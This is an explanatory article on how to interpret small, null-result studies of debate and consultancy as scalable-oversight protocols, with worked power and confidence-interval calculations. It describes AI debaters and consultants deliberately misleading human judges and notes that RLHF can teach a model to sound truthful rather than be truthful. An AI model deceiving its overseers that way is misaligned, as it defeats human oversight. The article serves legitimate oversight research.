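# When a "no effect" result from human judges is informative: small studies of debate and consultancy

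## What it means for a study of human judges to find no effect

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. The problem arises in training because companies train AI systems partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Users face a similar problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that language models increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, and reading such an argument is not enough to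 decide whether to accept its conclusion.

Researchers have proposed several protocols, meaning fixed procedures for helping a person assess answers from a more knowledgeable expert or AI system. The best known is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers hope that if one expert says something false, and the other can expose it, the judge will not be fooled. Debate therefore works only if lying convincingly to a human judge is harder than refuting the lie. This is an assumption about people, so researchers test it with human judges.

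Tests of debate have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate left judges more accurate about COVID-19 than a rival protocol did, while two experiments from 2022 found that debate did not help. The choice of whether to use debate is still open, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. A convincing finding of "no effect" would be a reason to drop debate and try something else, but many of the experiments are small, and a small experiment can easily miss a large effect.

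### The experiment

To find out whether a protocol works, a researcher needs questions whose answers she knows and the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters long, and gave each question two possible answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Only the experts could read the story, and this advantage stood in for that of a capable AI system over its supervisor. General knowledge is almost no help with questions about fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

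Each debater then defended one answer in writing, in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could be quoted from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue to another round. The main outcome is accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge ended up favoring the correct answer.

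An accuracy figure means little alone, so these studies compare conditions. One common comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Researchers usually assign the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the consultant deliberately misleads the judge in half the sessions and there is no opponent to point this out. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round could contain as much argument as a round of debate.

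The other comparison is the unaided baseline, where the judge answers without any expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this direct question-answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A variant is to question the same person twice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and asked for an answer both before and after the debate. The first answer shows how much the judge already knew or believed.

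The accuracy gain is the accuracy in one condition minus the accuracy in a named comparison condition, in percentage points. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with the unaided baseline, debate brought a small advantage or none on tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. They suspect that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. A claim that debate has no effect is therefore incomplete unless it names the comparison condition.

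### What 80 judgments can detect

Suppose judges answer 75% of questions correctly after consultancy and 85% after debate, so that debate truly adds 10 points and removes two fifths of their errors. A team that does not know this collects 80 judgments in each condition, a realistic number given that Michael and colleagues had 87 debates and 76 consultancies with AI debaters. Suppose also that the team's results happen to match the true rates exactly, with 60 of 80 judgments correct after consultancy and 68 of 80 after debate.

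The team now calculates a p-value. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two protocols were equally good and the calculation's other assumptions held (for instance, that the judgments are independent). Here the p-value is about 0.11. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, so this team has a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference.

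A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. The p-value of 0.11 therefore does not mean there is an 11% chance that debate is useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among 25 common misreadings. A large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and they may be just as unsurprising if there were a big one.

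A confidence interval shows how big. Roughly, the 95% interval contains every gain that a test at the 0.05 level would fail to reject. To get it, the team first works out the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 80 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 80) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −2 to +22 points, so it includes both zero and a gain of 20 points. Any single interval either contains the true gain or does not, and "95%" means that across many valid studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain it.

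Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If many teams ran this experiment, their estimates would average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A team would need an estimate of roughly 12 points or more to reach significance, and only about 36% of teams would get one. Nearly two in three would report no significant difference, even though the protocol removes two fifths of the judges' errors.

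The 36% of studies that reached significance would all overstate the true gain, because the observed gain must be at least 12 points to be significant.

Low power also produces disagreement between studies. If two teams run this experiment independently, both detect the gain 13% of the time and both miss it 41% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one team reports that debate works and the other reports finding no effect, although they ran the same experiment. Greenland and colleagues make the same calculation for studies with 80% power, a common target, and find that about one pair in three will still split. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, shows how much p-values vary at 50% power. In a simulated series of identical experiments on a real effect, one run produced a p-value of 0.028 and another 0.817. The conflicting results on debate could therefore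 come from real differences between the studies or from chance in small samples, and counting significant and non-significant results cannot show which.

### Absence of evidence

The same problem arose in medicine decades earlier. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling trials "negative" when they show no significant difference. The word suggests that the treatments were shown to be equal, but usually the trial has only failed to show that they differ.

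Altman and Bland's example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial needed 1,800 patients by its own planning calculation but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference it was looking for existed. The trial's report nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also pointed to the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors give after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate this because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

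The warning has had limited success. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that among psychology articles from 2009 to 2021 that discussed a non-significant finding, 76% to 85% treated it as showing no effect.

Some null results are good evidence that an effect is absent or too small to matter, so it is a mistake to dismiss them all as uninformative. Dienes complains that researchers have no coherent reason for treating a given null result as evidence of no effect or as uninformative, when they could often use the data to tell which it is.

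### Three studies with the same estimate

Whether a "no effect" result is informative depends on the interval around the measured gain and on how large a gain would matter. Suppose a laboratory would run debates only if they raised accuracy by at least 10 points over consultancy. Those 10 points are its smallest gain of interest, the least that would change its decision, and it should set that figure before seeing any data. Now suppose three hypothetical studies each measure a gain of 4 points, from 75% accuracy with consultancy to 79% with debate.

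| Judgments per condition | p-value | 95% interval for the gain | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.009 | +1 to +7 points | An effect, smaller than the laboratory needs |
| 540 | 0.12 | −1 to +9 points | Informative null |
| 80 | 0.55 | −9 to +17 points | Inconclusive |

The study with 1,500 judgments shows that debate helps, since its interval lies wholly above zero, but it also shows that the gain is too small for this laboratory. A large study can establish both that a gain exists and that it is not worth having.

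With 540 judgments, the result is null because the interval contains zero. But the whole interval is below 10 points, so the laboratory has its answer and can spend its money elsewhere. This is an informative null, which means that its interval excludes every gain large enough to matter. The study with 80 judgments is also null, but its interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17, so it doesn't settle the laboratory's question. A result like this, whose interval contains both zero and gains large enough to matter, is inconclusive.

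These labels depend on both the interval and the threshold. A laboratory that would act on a gain of 5 points would have to call the middle study inconclusive, because its interval runs up to 9. Anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the data could choose one that gave the label they wanted.

The p-value is a poor guide to whether a null result shows equivalence or is merely inconclusive. Ciapponi, Belizán and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *There is life beyond the statistical significance* with two hypothetical trials. The first has a p-value of 0.70 and a very narrow confidence interval, which shows that the treatments are equivalent. The second has a higher p-value, 0.90, but its interval is so wide that it allows both important benefit and important harm. The policy in *Time to restrict the use of p-values in Acta Orthopaedica* lets authors in that surgical journal conclude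 "no difference" only if the 95% interval excludes every clinically important difference.

In a study by Carro and colleagues, some judges read a debate and then ruled on the statement it was about, while others ruled on a different statement from the same topic. Accuracy was almost identical, at 57.6% and 58.4%, and the researchers took this to suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. It may, but their interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the result doesn't rule out a 13-point loss in accuracy when the question changes.

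"Excludes" is slightly too strong a word. Greenland and colleagues caution that an interval rules out a gain only given the assumptions used to compute it. In studies of judges, the assumption that judgments are independent is doubtful, because the same people often judge many questions and several questions may concern one story.

### Which judges, which task, which debaters

Suppose a study gets all this right and collects 5,000 judgments per condition, using Michael and colleagues' stories and an AI system as the debater. It finds 80% accuracy both with and without debate. If the judgments are independent, the confidence interval for the difference extends only about 1.6 points either side of zero. Hardly anyone would call that inconclusive, but the result would still be about short science-fiction stories and one AI system, with judges who had no opinion beforehand.

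More data of the same kind will show which gains can be ruled out, but not whether the result holds for other judges, tasks and protocols. There are good reasons to expect these differences to matter. Kenton and colleagues found that the advantage of debate over the unaided baseline depended on the type of task, and that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges. Their judges were AI models, which limits what the study implies about people. Michael and colleagues note that their experts' only built-in advantage was having read the story. An AI system that reasons better than its judge has a different kind of advantage, and debate may work better or worse in that case.

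The two questions are easy to confuse when explaining a null result. Michael and colleagues reported a gain from debate between human experts but "no difference" when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, argued instead. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for debate to show its value, or that they had not worked hard enough on its instructions. Both are reasonable points about scope, but they are explanations of why debate made no difference with GPT-4, and it is fair to ask first whether 87 debates and 76 consultancies were enough to rule out a worthwhile difference. Several hundred more sessions with GPT-4 could have answered that, but they would not have shown what happens with a better debater.

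## Choosing the smallest accuracy gain worth detecting

Whether 87 debates and 76 consultancies are enough to rule out a worthwhile accuracy gain from debate depends on how many percentage points count as worthwhile. That number depends on what debate would replace.

### The comparison condition

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned an AI model and answered again, and their accuracy rose to 71%. The model's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right 75% of the time. Questioning the model therefore raised accuracy by 16 percentage points over answering alone, but left it 4 points below what participants would have scored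 by accepting the model's answers.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that an unaided judge is too easy to beat, because a judge who has seen none of the story has less information than one who has read a debate about it. Like Kenton and colleagues, they also consider consultancy too easy to beat. Consultancy is a deliberate worst case, so a gain over it does not show a gain over what companies do now.

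Deferring to the model is a realistic alternative wherever the model already outperforms the judge, and Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test protocols against it. Deference can be nearly impossible to beat. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would score very well but provide no oversight. If a protocol fails to beat deference, that is a good reason not to overrule today's model, but the result is little evidence of whether the protocol would catch a model that had started to lie.

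Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with an "agent score difference", which compares the probability the judge assigns to an AI system's answer when the system argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The measure suits a team choosing a protocol for training, because it shows how much a system gains by being honest. A team that wants correct verdicts still needs to measure accuracy, and a threshold set in accuracy points can't be applied to the agent score difference.

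In a comparison of debate with consultancy, for example, Michael and colleagues measured 74% accuracy with human consultants and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for their questions.

### Cost

Instead of using a protocol that costs more per judgment, we could spend the same money on a larger number of cheaper judgments and combine them. The break-even point is the accuracy gain at which the more expensive protocol is as accurate as the combined cheaper judgments.

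Suppose several judges answer the same two-choice question independently, and each is correct with probability p. Score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. The expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who never errs. Averaging n answers leaves the expected score alone and divides its standard deviation by √n. The standard deviation of one answer is at most 1, so the average sits at least (2p − 1)√n standard deviations above zero, and the majority is wrong only when the average falls below zero. To keep the combined answer equally reliable, n must therefore scale roughly as

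n ∝ 1/(2p − 1)².

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) proves a result of this form for online labeling, where many low-paid workers label the same items. The number of labels each item needs is proportional to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² across workers.

A protocol that costs c times as much per label as the baseline breaks even when it needs 1/c as many labels. By the formula, its accuracy must then be √c times as far above 50% as the baseline's. Consultancy, at 74%, is 24 points above 50%. A protocol that costs 1.5 times as much must be 24 × √1.5 ≈ 29.4 points above, which is 79.4% accuracy, a gain of about 5 points. At double the cost it needs 83.9%, a gain of about 10 points, and at triple the cost it needs 91.6%, which is almost the ceiling.

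The cost ratio can also be below 1. Michael and colleagues found that human debates were 68% as long as consultancies. If only the judge's reading time counted, debate would break even at about 70% accuracy, 4 points below consultancy. But debate needs two experts, so it loses this advantage if experts are expensive.

The formula is rough because it sets the standard deviation of one answer to 1. The actual value is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.88 at 74% accuracy. Using this expression lowers the break-even point at 1.5 times the cost to 77.8%, a gain of about 4 points. The discrepancy grows at higher accuracy. From a baseline of 90%, the break-even point is 99% with the simple formula and about 93% with the fuller one.

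Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Karger and colleagues assume that a worker is equally likely to err on every item, so no item is more misleading than another. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ, however many judges there are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

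People may share fewer errors than AI models do, but they do share some. Michael and colleagues classified the debates that judges got wrong and found that in 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Another judge might well have the same intuition, so hiring more judges doesn't correct mistakes of this kind. A protocol that does correct them is therefore worth more than the break-even formula implies. A protocol that only prevents random slips still has to meet the formula's break-even point, because extra judges would remove those slips anyway.

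### Share of the remaining gap

Cost figures are often missing, and a team may care more about how much of the judge's disadvantage a protocol removes. That disadvantage is 18.5 points, the gap between 74% accuracy and the 92.5% ceiling. A gain of 5 points closes about a quarter of the gap, and a gain of 10 points closes about half.

Setting the threshold as a fraction of the gap between baseline accuracy and the ceiling adjusts it to the task. With the same ceiling, a 10-point gain is ambitious but possible from 74% and impossible from 85%. But researchers still have to justify choosing a quarter of the gap, and the ceiling is itself an estimate. Michael and colleagues think theirs may be too low. If the true ceiling were 97%, a 10-point gain from 74% would close 43% of the gap instead of 54%.

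The method is also impractical when the gap is small. With a baseline of 90%, a quarter of the gap is about 0.6 percentage points. A study would need roughly 28,000 independent judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of excluding a gain that small if the protocol had no effect.

Some decisions require a fixed level of reliability, regardless of how much of the gap must be closed to reach it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument for deploying an AI system trained with debate. The argument holds only if the system errs in no more than a small fraction of cases and is used where errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. A team using such an argument would have to work out how accurate its judges must be for training to produce a system that reliable. If judges had to be 90% accurate, a protocol that raised their accuracy from 74% to 84%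 would fall short, even though it had closed half the gap.

### Earlier effects

A team could also take the threshold from an earlier study. Michael and colleagues found a 10-point accuracy gain with human debaters, and other debate studies have reported gains of roughly that size, so the team might test whether its data rule out a 10-point gain.

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), which advises medical researchers on planning trials, separates differences that are important to someone from differences that are realistic. Earlier results are evidence about what is realistic, but they do not show that a smaller gain would be useless. A study that rules out a gain of 10 points may therefore have missed a gain of 6 points that somebody would have found useful.

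Published gains are also likely to be too large. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, gives an extreme case. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and journals publish only significant results, published estimates from studies with 20 people per group will average 0.78. Michael and colleagues' gain had a p-value of 0.04. With 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, they needed an observed gain of roughly 10 points to reach significance, so the true gain could easily be smaller.

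Simonsohn's alternative, in *Small telescopes* (2015), uses the original study's sample size instead of its estimated effect. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* explains the rule and applies it to a brain-stimulation experiment. The replicators calculate the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then test whether their own data exclude effects that large. If so, an effect may still exist, but the original sample was too small to have even a 33% chance of detecting it.

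If the judgments are treated as independent, Michael and colleagues' study of human debates had a 33% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 percentage points. Simonsohn recommends making a replication 2.5 times the size of the original, which here means 385 debates and 240 consultancies. If the true gain is zero, a replication of that size has about an 80% chance of ruling out an 8-point gain.

The rule is good for judging whether an earlier finding deserved belief. It is an odd guide to whether debate is worth using, because the threshold depends on how small the first study was. If Michael and colleagues had collected a quarter as much data, the threshold would have been about twice as high, though the value of an accurate judgment would not have changed.

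### Conventional sizes

When researchers have no other basis for a threshold, they often use a conventional value of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is considered a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Confirmation bias*, for example, Recchia and colleagues chose their sample size to give 85% power to detect d = 0.2 when comparing assisted participants with the model alone, and gave no reason why an effect of that size would matter.

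In their study, d = 0.2 was about 4 points, because participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. Much of that variation arose because each person answered only four questions. With sixteen questions each, the standard deviation could fall by nearly half, and d = 0.2 would then be little more than 2 points, even though the protocol, the people and the value of a correct answer would be the same.

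For yes-or-no outcomes, Cook and colleagues equate d = 0.2 with an odds ratio of about 1.44. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds under one protocol divided by the odds under the other. An odds ratio of 1.44 takes accuracy from 50% to 59%, from 74% to 80.4%, or from 90% to 92.8%. A laboratory has little apparent reason to want 9 points in one case and accept 3 in another just because both count as "small". Cook and colleagues call relying on a standardized effect size alone a last resort, and the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises setting thresholds in the original units.

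Recent studies in other fields show how hard this advice is to follow. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the researchers looked for a substantive basis for the choice, found none and settled on d = 0.10. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) write in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that a margin should come from the intended use, but for one analysis they take their margin of 0.20 standard deviations from Cohen's benchmark.

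In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 job seekers to choose between hiring systems, to test whether a right of appeal mattered more when a system made more mistakes. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 percentage points in the probability of choosing a system would be negligible. They call this limit a substantive judgment and also report results under stricter and looser limits. The result for appeals held even at 3 points, so a reader who thinks 5 is too generous can still use it.

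Researchers set many of the remaining thresholds by budget. According to the primer *Equivalence Tests*, psychologists often start with the largest sample they are willing to collect and work backwards to the smallest effect it can detect. A team that could afford 80 judgments per condition would set its threshold, based only on its resources, at a gain of 16 or 17 points over a 74% baseline, which is nearly the whole distance to the ceiling.

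### Points or odds, one side or two

Suppose one protocol raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and another, on easier questions, raises it from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large in percentage points, but its odds ratio is smaller (1.56 versus 2.11) because the first protocol cuts the error rate by a quarter while the second halves it. When accuracy is already near 100%, a modest gain in points can be a large change in the odds. A study with a baseline accuracy of 90% could therefore rule out every gain above 5 points and still allow an odds ratio of 2.

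Percentage points are usually the better scale for a decision about judges, since they show how many more answers out of 100 judges get right. If every wrong verdict does the same harm, 10 fewer errors per 100 prevent twice as much harm as 5 fewer. Odds ratios are more useful when the aim is to make rare failures even rarer. However, they treat 100% as the maximum accuracy, which is misleading when some questions are ambiguous and the real maximum is 92.5%. Cook and colleagues ask researchers who use both scales to say which takes priority, and to report the accuracy in the comparison condition so that readers can convert between the scales.

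A threshold in one direction is often enough. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt debate will reject it whether it has no effect on judges' accuracy or lowers it. The laboratory therefore only needs to know that the gain is below, say, 5 points, which depends only on the upper end of the interval. Testing in one direction also requires less data. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, excluding effects beyond half a standard deviation takes 70 people per group in one direction, compared with 88 in both.

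A laboratory that wants to save money by replacing consultancy with a shorter protocol needs the lower end of the interval instead, to check that accuracy will not fall by more than it can tolerate. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Both ends matter only when a gain and a loss would each change what someone does, or when a researcher wants to claim that two protocols are interchangeable.

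### Fixing the threshold in advance

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a tradeoff in choosing the threshold. A study has little power to exclude an effect if the threshold is too small, but excluding one is meaningless if the threshold is too large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends that researchers choose and justify the threshold before they see the data.

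Shao and colleagues show how much it can matter to fix the margin in advance. They tested whether GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in survey experiments, and counted a success when its prediction matched the human result within the margin and a prediction of "no effect" did not. With the margin fixed at 0.20 standard deviations, a simulation that ignored the treatments would have scored about 1.6 successes by chance in 156 comparisons. If the researchers could pick a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the same simulation could be expected to score about 49.

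Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, so a formal guarantee tied to that margin is worth little. They would instead report the smallest bound that the data support. Researchers might conclude, for example, with 95% confidence, that the gain is below 9 points. A laboratory that needs a gain of 10 points and one that needs 5 can both use that result without accepting the researchers' opinion about what size of gain matters.

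Critics reply that such a bound cannot confirm anything, since an exact repetition of the study would exclude the same value only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound should be judged by how useful it is to someone making a decision. Their method still requires the researcher to fix the confidence level before seeing the data. A researcher who tries several levels and keeps the most attractive bound loses the guarantee, unless the calculation uses e-values, a measure of evidence that allows for this kind of choice.

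The bound is more informative than a verdict of "equivalent" or "not equivalent", and researchers should always report it. But a laboratory reading it still needs its own threshold, and if it chooses one after seeing a bound of 9 points, it can rationalize a threshold of 10 as easily as a researcher can.

Once an experiment is public, a reader can no longer set the threshold in advance, but can still derive one from costs and the remaining accuracy gap, without consulting the null result. For debate compared with consultancy at a 74% baseline, a threshold of 5 points is defensible on both grounds, and 10 points is defensible for a laboratory that expects its costs to double.

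## Putting a confidence interval on a gain in judge accuracy

To compare a threshold of 5 or 10 points with a real result, we need a confidence interval for the gain. Michael and colleagues report enough detail to calculate one, and they found both a significant gain from debate between humans and a null result with GPT-4. The basic interval takes one line of arithmetic, but it assumes that every judgment is independent. These judgments were not independent, so a realistic interval is wider.

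### Nineteen people, four conditions

The study had only 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal argument. They were probably much better at judging arguments than most people.

Michael and colleagues took their questions from the QuALITY dataset, keeping those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that could be settled by a sentence or two of the story, since a debater could have won those with a single quotation.

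Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, and competed on a leaderboard. A judge's score for a session was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge asked for another round).

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores −1 for saying 50%, −0.15 for putting 90% on the correct answer, and −3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one. Judges therefore do best on average by stating their true confidence.

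The experts were either humans or GPT-4, and they either debated or acted as consultants. Humans judged all 413 sessions across these four conditions.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84.4% | 2.9 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74.0% | 4.5 points |
| AI debate | 87 | 68 | 78.2% | 4.4 points |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80.3% | 4.6 points |

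Michael and colleagues published rounded percentages instead of counts. For three of the conditions, only one count rounds to the published figure. For human debate, their breakdown of judges' mistakes fits 24 wrong verdicts, which leaves 130 correct ones.

The high figure for AI consultancy is partly due to GPT-4 being a poor liar, so consultancy with this model was not the worst case it was meant to be. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 87% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of those where it argued for the right one.

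### The two contrasts

If the judgments are independent, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of judgments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same calculation for comparing two AI models whose scores come from separate sets of questions. For human debate against human consultancy, it gives

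√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points.

The measured gain is 10.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 21 points (1.96 standard errors either side). Consultancy is only 18.5 points below the estimated ceiling, so the data are consistent with anything from a negligible gain to the largest the task allows.

The lower end is so close to zero that whether the result is significant depends on the formula. A test that pools the two groups to estimate the standard error gives a p-value of 0.043, which matches the reported 0.04. The unpooled formula above gives 0.051. Yates's continuity correction, a common correction for small samples, gives 0.063. One table in the paper lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and if the judge got the extra one right, the unpooled p-value falls to 0.048. The interval runs from roughly 0 to 21 points in every version, so these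 differences shouldn't change anyone's opinion of debate.

Later evidence makes a real gain more plausible. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used different judges and questions about COVID-19, and found a similar gap, with 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were 2 points less accurate with debate than with consultancy. The standard error is 6.4 points, and the interval runs from about −14.5 to +10.5 points. This range includes zero, gains of 5 and 10 points, and losses large enough to make debate a bad idea.

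It is tempting to conclude that debate works with human debaters and fails with GPT-4, but this needs a test of its own. The gain was 12.6 points larger with humans than with GPT-4. The standard error of that figure combines the errors of both contrasts:

√(5.3² + 6.4²) ≈ 8.3 points.

The interval for the difference between the two gains runs from −4 to +29 points, so the gains could easily be the same. Michael and colleagues also suggest that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Each change was about 6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Advocates of debate would predict this pattern, but 413 sessions are too few to confirm it.

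### Judgments that share a judge or a story

All these intervals assume that the judgments are independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not strictly true. They asked several questions about each story, sometimes ran several debates on the same question, and had a different mix of people in each condition.

Suppose each judge decides m sessions, and any two verdicts by the same judge have correlation ρ. This is the intraclass correlation (ICC), and it is high when some judges are reliably better than others. If a single verdict has variance σ², the sum of one judge's verdicts has variance

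mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the verdicts were independent, the variance would be mσ². Clustering multiplies this variance by the factor in brackets, called the design effect, and multiplies the standard error by the square root of that factor.

Even a small correlation within clusters can greatly increase the sample size a study needs when the clusters are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of 20 learners per group and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many people as it would without clustering.

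If all 19 participants had judged equally often, each would have decided about eight of the 154 human debates. At an ICC of 0.1, the design effect would then be 1.7, and the 154 debates would carry as much information as 90 independent ones. Clustering by story has a smaller effect. There were 2.9 human debates per story on average, so the same ICC would give a design effect of 1.2.

Judges did not share the work equally, which widens the interval further. Two people judged 36 of the human debates between them. For unequal clusters, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the largest cluster size in the formula as a cautious choice. With 18 debates per judge, the design effect would be 2.7.

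Nobody knows the ICC in advance, and it varies a great deal between tasks. Miller compared standard errors with and without adjusting for clustering when AI models answered several questions about each passage. On DROP, a test with about 16 questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large. On RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. Michael and colleagues have released their sessions as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (2023), which should help others estimate the correlations for human judges.

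### When the same judges serve in both conditions

The design effect can overstate the uncertainty in a comparison. Suppose one judge is 10 points more accurate than average in both debates and consultancies. If she judges only debates, she makes debate look better than it is, but if she judges equal numbers of each, she raises both accuracies by the same amount and the difference doesn't change.

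Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) set this out formally in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. When everyone takes part in both conditions, differences in people's overall level drop out of the standard error of the condition difference, but differences in how much each person gains remain. For example, one judge may be excellent at cross-examining a consultant and gain nothing from a debate, while another may not notice any lies without an opposing debater.

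Suppose J judges each decide m sessions in each condition, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one judge to another. If accuracy is around p in both conditions, the variance of the measured gain is approximately

τ²/J + 2p(1 − p)/(Jm).

More sessions per judge shrink the second term but not the first. With 19 judges, four sessions each per condition, 79% accuracy and a τ of 15 points, the standard error is 7.4 points. Collecting ten times as many sessions from the same 19 judges would reduce it to 4.0 points, while spreading that larger number of sessions over 190 judges would reduce it to 2.4 points. With only 19 judges, the standard error cannot fall below 15/√19, or 3.4 points, however many sessions each one judges.

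The cancellation was incomplete in the study by Michael and colleagues because people divided their time between the conditions in different proportions. Two judges decided 36 human debates between them and got every one right. The remaining judges were correct in 94 of 118, or 80%. Nearly 5 of the 10.5 points in the measured gain depend on having those two judges in the debate group, so it matters how many consultancies they judged, if any, and how well they did. It would still be unfair to discard the best judges after seeing their scores.

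### Judges and questions at once

The questions in a study are a sample, as the judges are. Debate may help a lot on a question where the liar must invent a scene, because the opponent can quote the real one, and help little where the two answers differ only slightly in meaning. A laboratory wants to know how much debate would help on new questions, so its confidence interval has to account for variation across questions as well as across judges.

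Psychologists know this problem from Clark's 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An experimenter who tests many people on one list of words has good evidence about those words but may have poor evidence about words in general. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations and found that tests which neglected one source of variation could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

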